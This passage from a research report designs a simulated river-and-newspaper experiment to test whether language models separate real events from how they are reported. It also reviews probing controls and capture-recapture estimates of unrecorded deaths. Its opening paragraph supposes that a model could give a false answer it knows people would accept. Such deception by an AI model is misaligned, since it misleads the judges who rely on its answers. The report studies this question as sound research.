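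A model might already know something important that no person could check, and give a false answer because people would accept it. This is still conjecture, and none of these experiments found such a case. Mallen and colleagues deliberately taught their models the wrong answers, and the vault is imaginary. To find a real case, researchers would need questions that the judges get wrong and the model can answer, and a way to establish the true answers without relying on the judges or the model.

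## An experiment that measures the three kinds of knowledge separately

In a simulated world, a program determines everything that happens, so researchers know the true answers without relying on human judges or the model. The design below is original to this report, and no published experiment combines all its parts. It independently varies what happens, which events reporters write about, and how they phrase their reports.

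The world has several hundred regions, each with one river. The river rises on rainy days, falls on dry ones, and floods when its level passes a fixed mark. Two newspapers, the Gazette and the Courier, publish a short edition for every region every day. When a river floods, each newspaper reports it with a probability the researcher sets for that newspaper and region. Neither newspaper invents floods or copies the other. Each report uses either "flooded" or "burst its banks" to describe the flood.

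The researcher draws the flood rate, the reporting rates and the mix of phrases separately for each region. Frequent floods therefore go with thin coverage as often as with full coverage. A transformer then learns to predict the text of the editions. Two of the regions look like this:

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Days with a flood | 20% | 5% |
| Floods that the Gazette reports | 10% | 80% |
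| Days with a Gazette report | 2% | 4% |
| Floods that the Courier reports | 5% | 60% |
| Days with a Courier report | 1% | 3% |
| Reports that say "flooded" | 75% | 25% |

Region A floods four times as often as region B, but a model that treats the frequency of Gazette reports as the frequency of floods will predict that region B floods twice as often as region A.

A model can't correct this mistake from the Gazette's reports alone, just as twenty fire reports weren't enough to tell the three towns apart, but it can if it also uses the Courier's. In region A, the Gazette covers one in ten of the floods that the Courier reports. The newspapers choose which floods to cover independently, so the Gazette should also cover about one in ten of all floods. It reports floods on 2% of days, so floods should happen on about 20% of days. Neither newspaper reports floods at their true rate, so a model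 can't get the right answer by imitating one of them.

The training text also needs to show that a question about floods is different from a question about reports. So for half of the regions, not including A and B, it contains an almanac that states whether the river flooded on randomly chosen days. The almanac appears next to the newspapers for those days.

### Three tests

1. Wording: the prompt begins a flood report from one of the regions, and the researcher measures how the model divides its probability between "flooded" and "burst its banks".
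2. Reporting: the prompt gives an almanac entry for a flood, followed by the heading of that day's Gazette. The researcher measures the probability that the edition reports the flood.
3. World: the prompt gives the almanac's heading for a day chosen at random, and the researcher measures the probability that the entry records a flood.

The table shows the expected answers from models with only one kind of knowledge. Each cell gives the answer for region A, the answer for region B and the average error in percentage points. A model that lacks the knowledge a test requires is assumed to give the midpoint of the correct answers for both regions. The model with only word associations uses the frequency of Gazette reports in the second and third tests.

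| | Wording: "flooded" | Reporting: Gazette covers the flood | World: flood on a random day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 75% / 25% | 10% / 80% | 20% / 5% |
| Word associations only | 75% / 25% (0) | 2% / 4% (42) | 2% / 4% (9.5) |
| World only | 50% / 50% (25) | 45% / 45% (35) | 20% / 5% (0) |
| Reporting practice only | 75% / 25% (0) | 10% / 80% (0) | 12.5% / 12.5% (7.5) |

Region B alone would be a poor test of world knowledge, because 4% is close to the correct 5%. The average error can also be misleading. In the third test, the model that knows only reporting practice can't tell which region floods more, but its error is smaller than that of the model with word associations. Researchers should therefore also check whether a model ranks the regions correctly.

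A harder question uses days on which neither newspaper mentions a flood:

P(flood | no report) = P(flood) × P(no report | flood) / P(no report)

For region A, this is 0.20 × 0.90 × 0.95 / 0.971, or 17.6%. For region B, it is 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.40 / 0.954, or 0.4%. Silence is good evidence of a dry day in region B but almost none in region A. A model needs to combine its knowledge of the rivers and the newspapers to get both answers right.

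The tests have two weaknesses. First, a model could pass the second test with richer word associations, by counting how often a Gazette report accompanies a Courier report. Second, the almanac is always right, so the third test can't distinguish "it flooded" from "the almanac will say that it flooded". To separate these, the researcher could train another model with an almanac that lists every Sunday as dry. That model should learn to predict "dry" for Sundays, but a probe trained on weekdays might still find a flood in the model's activations on a Sunday between two days of flooding.

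### When the rivers or the newspapers change

Suppose the Gazette's reports from region A double, from 2% of days to 4%. Either the river has started to flood more often or the Gazette has started to cover it more closely:

| | Days with a Gazette report | Gazette covers a known flood | Flood on a random day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Floods double | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| The Gazette's reporting rate doubles | 4% | 20% | 20% |

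The researcher gives the model new editions of both newspapers, either in the prompt or through further training. Over 10,000 days, the Courier's reports rise from about 100 to about 200 if floods double, but stay at about 100 if only the Gazette changes. A model that separates the world from reporting practice should change its answer to one test but not to the other. In an easier version, the researcher states the change in the prompt, for example that the Gazette has opened an office in region A.

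The researcher can also change only the phrases, so that region A's reports mostly say "burst its banks". This should affect only the first test. Kamath and colleagues made a similar change with human annotators by giving them new instructions.

### Experiments that come close

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) built a world from five hidden processes running side by side, merged their outputs into a single token at each step, and trained a network on the tokens. Tracking every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take only 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations, so it had evidently separated the processes.

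This is encouraging, but the processes had no reporters, and every step produced a token. Omissions make separation harder. If the Gazette rarely mentions a river, then either the river is calm or the Gazette ignores it, and evidence for one explanation counts against the other. A model that estimates the river's behavior and the Gazette's coverage independently misses this connection. Shai and colleagues created a similar problem by replacing some tokens with random ones. Their networks first learned separate estimates, even though this made their predictions worse, and connected them only later in training. A small or briefly trained model might therefore fail the flood tests even if the text contains enough information to pass them.

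Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on the actions of two simulated agents that respond to each other. Linear probes recovered what an ideal observer would conclude about each agent's hidden state, with an R-squared of at least 0.992. When the researchers replaced the represented state of one agent, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to the right ones for the new state, although such edits didn't work well for some processes. This is strong causal evidence, but the training text included every action. The researchers also found that merging different actions into one symbol can disrupt the separation. Selective reporting may do the same, because it also makes different histories look alike.

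Other experiments have varied the writers. The imaginary writers in the experiment by Joshi and colleagues could be wrong, but what an event was didn't affect whether they reported it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) used a toy encyclopedia whose authors believed conflicting sets of propositions. A linear probe on the trained network could identify the author of a passage, but the network's own samples didn't describe one consistent world. The encyclopedia had no separate record of the truth, so the experiment couldn't test whether the network knew it.

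Ravfogel and colleagues gave every subject one correct attribute, but that attribute also appeared most often with the subject. Their truth direction could therefore equally be a direction for what the text usually says. Regions A and B separate truth from what the text usually says, because the rarer floods are reported more often.

In some recent studies, the model learns about the source from the prompt. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) gives fictional informants different track records and has them make identical claims. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), a model uses a report that is truthful 80% of the time to judge which of two urns a chip came from, and separately estimates the reporter's reliability. Asking for both answers helps because a model can identify the better source without using that information. In *The SMeL Test* (2025),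 models called a Reuters article more trustworthy than one from an unknown source but still failed to rely on it. None of these studies tests what a model learns about a source in training. A source that sometimes lies also poses a different problem from one that leaves things out.

### Controls for a probing study

Suppose a probe can read region A's true flood rate from a model's activations. A convincing study would need these controls:

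1. Run the same tests and probes on static word vectors and on plain word counts from the training text.
2. Compare the model with a predictor that uses only the last few tokens. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses such predictors as a baseline, because a simple rule based on recent text can also predict well.
3. Train the probe on an untrained copy of the network. A good score there would come from the input and the probe.
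4. Test the probe on whole regions left out of its training data, so that it can't memorise a region's name and flood rate.
5. Change one factor at a time. To find the activations that track floods, vary the floods while the newspapers' habits and phrases stay the same, then do the same for the other two factors.
6. Relabel the activations with the river levels that the same weather would have produced under a different but equally complicated rule, and train a new probe, as in the test with redefined robot commands.
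7. Edit the represented flood rate and check that the answer to the third test changes while the answers to the first two don't. Compare this with an edit that should have no effect and with one taken from an unrelated passage, as Ehrlich and colleagues did.
8. Train another model without the Courier. It should rank regions A and B the wrong way round, and if it doesn't, something else in the text is giving the answer away.
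9. Repeat everything with new random starting values and newly drawn regions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues needed this precaution, because they were measuring a small effect.

The third and fifth controls come from the study by Shai and colleagues, who compared the network before and after training and varied one hidden process at a time.

### Estimating what nobody recorded

For real events, researchers usually have no complete list to use as an answer key. Capture-recapture estimates the missing number from the overlap between sources. Suppose two independent sources record 120 and 60 events, and 36 events appear in both. The first source has recorded 36 of the second's 60 events, or 60%. If it records 60% of all events, the total is 120 / 0.6:

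total ≈ 120 × 60 / 36 = 200

The sources recorded 144 different events between them, so they missed about 56. *All is Not Lost with Incomplete Datasets*, by the human rights statisticians at HRDAG, traces the method to John Graunt in the 1600s. In the simulated world, 100,000 days in region A would produce about 2,000 Gazette reports and 1,000 Courier reports, and 100 floods would appear in both. The estimate would be 2,000 × 1,000 / 100 = 20,000 floods, or 20% of days.

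The method fails if both sources follow the same interests. Here are 200 events recorded by two sources that both prefer news from the city:

| | Events | First source | Second source | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 100 | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| Countryside | 100 | 30 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 60 | 48 |

The sources still record 120 and 60 events, but the overlap has grown to 48, so the estimate falls to 120 × 60 / 48 = 150, even though neither source copied from the other. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that sources can become dependent because some cases are easier for all of them to record. Estimating the city and the countryside separately gives the correct figure of 100 each, but a researcher has to know which division matters. If the second source had copied all its events from the first, the overlap would be 60 and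 the estimate 120, wrongly implying that the first source had missed nothing.

Different interests cause the opposite error by reducing the overlap. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) uses lists of victims of Peru's internal conflict between 1980 and 2000. One list contains mostly people who were killed, while two others contain mostly people who disappeared. The method therefore assumes that the lists are independent only among victims with similar recorded characteristics.

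Researchers also have to decide which records describe the same event. If they miss six of the 36 matches in the first example, the estimate rises from 200 to 240. False matches lower the estimate. *Under-Reporting of Road Traffic Mortality in Developing Countries* compares hospital and police records from Lilongwe, Malawi. It counts two records as the same person if the sex, cause of injury and place match, the ages are within five years, and the times are within three hours. One of these details can be missing.

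### Frogs that nobody saw

Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey ponds for frogs, because a visitor may miss frogs that are there. Their site occupancy models separate presence from detection. FRB-CESAB's *Occupancy models in R* (2026) gives the basic version:

zᵢ ~ Bernoulli(ψ)

yᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(zᵢ × p)

Here zᵢ is 1 if pond i has frogs and 0 if it doesn't, and ψ is the probability that it does. The observation yᵢⱼ is 1 if the visitor finds frogs on visit j, and p is the probability of finding frogs that are present. "Bernoulli" means a yes-or-no draw with the given probability. The product zᵢ × p is zero in a pond without frogs, so the model assumes that nobody reports frogs that aren't there.

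Suppose 50 of 100 ponds have frogs, and a visitor to one of those 50 finds them 40% of the time. The chance of missing them on all three of three visits is 0.6³, or 21.6%, so a survey that visits each pond three times should find frogs in about 39 ponds. The ponds where visitors found frogs on some visits but not others show how often visitors miss them, and the model can use this to correct the count. In the simulated world, each day takes the place of a pond and each newspaper that of a visit.

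Detection and presence may also be related. Frogs might be noisier where there are more of them, or newspapers might ignore floods where floods are common, as in region A. *On site occupancy models with heterogeneity* (2022) finds that the estimate can then be too high, too low or about right, depending on how the two are related. It also finds that a good model of detection matters more than a good model of presence. A researcher who wants to know what happened should therefore spend much of their effort studying the reporters.

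### Counting deaths in war

*War-time mortality in Sudan* (Dahab, AbuKoura and colleagues, 2025) applied capture-recapture to deaths in Khartoum State during the first 14 months of the war. The three lists came from a public survey, a survey sent through private networks, and obituaries on social media. With three lists, the researchers could allow for some pairs of lists overlapping more than chance would predict, which is impossible with only two. They estimated that there were 61,202 deaths from all causes and that 95% of them were on none of the lists.

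The 95% interval is very wide, from 22,286 to 209,151. Similar names made it difficult to match people across the lists, and the most extreme matching rules gave estimates from 21,000 to 211,000. The study is good evidence that most deaths went unrecorded, but its estimate is too imprecise for grading a model's answer. Its estimate of violent deaths in Khartoum alone, 26,024, was higher than ACLED's count of 20,178 for the whole country. ACLED says it counts a death only when a source reports it as the immediate result of a specific violent incident, so the two figures measure somewhat different things.

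Researchers have an outside check on the Ministry of Health's count of deaths in Gaza. Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues (2025), in *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip*, applied capture-recapture to three lists, two of them from the ministry, to estimate deaths from injury up to June 2024. Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, instead surveyed 2,000 households about who had lived there before the war and what had happened to them. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths by early January 2025, with a 95% interval from 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry's count was 34.7% below this estimate, and Spagat and colleagues put it 39.1% below the capture-recapture estimate for the earlier period.

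The survey didn't use the ministry's lists, so this agreement makes it less likely that dependence between those lists badly distorted the first estimate. But interviewers couldn't enter the north of Gaza or Rafah, so they interviewed displaced people from those areas and had to assume that a similar share of those who stayed had died.

In *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, Zens and Sigman (2026) deal with problems that would also arise with web text. They sorted the sources behind a database of migrant deaths into four groups: international organisations, governments, aid groups and the media. Because the media may repeat government press releases, the statistical model allows for dependence between the groups. The database's staff may also stop looking for sources once they have confirmed an incident, so a source missing from an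 entry may still have reported the incident.

The database contains 25,712 deaths from 2014 to 2025, and Zens and Sigman estimate that the true number was between 30,426 and 39,172. They think the database includes 66–85% of deaths but only 60–71% of deadly incidents, because small incidents are more likely to go unrecorded. A model that learned from these records would therefore underestimate how often deadly incidents happen and overestimate how many people die in a typical one.

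### Testing a model on real events

To adapt the three tests to real events, a researcher would look for pairs of places like regions A and B, where the place with more coverage had fewer events. The estimates must be precise enough to show which place had more events. The best cases have a nearly complete record. *The underreported death toll of wars* describes one such record, the Kosovo Memory Book, which researchers think includes nearly all the deaths in the Kosovo conflict. It also cites a study of Afghanistan in which international news covered only 28.5% of deadly insurgent attacks in 2008. Such a figure could serve as an answer to the second test.

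The researcher would ask the model how many events happened in each place, what share of them the press covered, and how a particular newspaper would describe one of the events. These questions are less controlled than the simulated ones, because nobody assigned the newspapers their habits at random. The model may also have read the study that supplied the correct answer, in which case its success would show only that it had read that study. The researcher could avoid this problem by keeping such studies out of the training text or by using estimates published after training ended.
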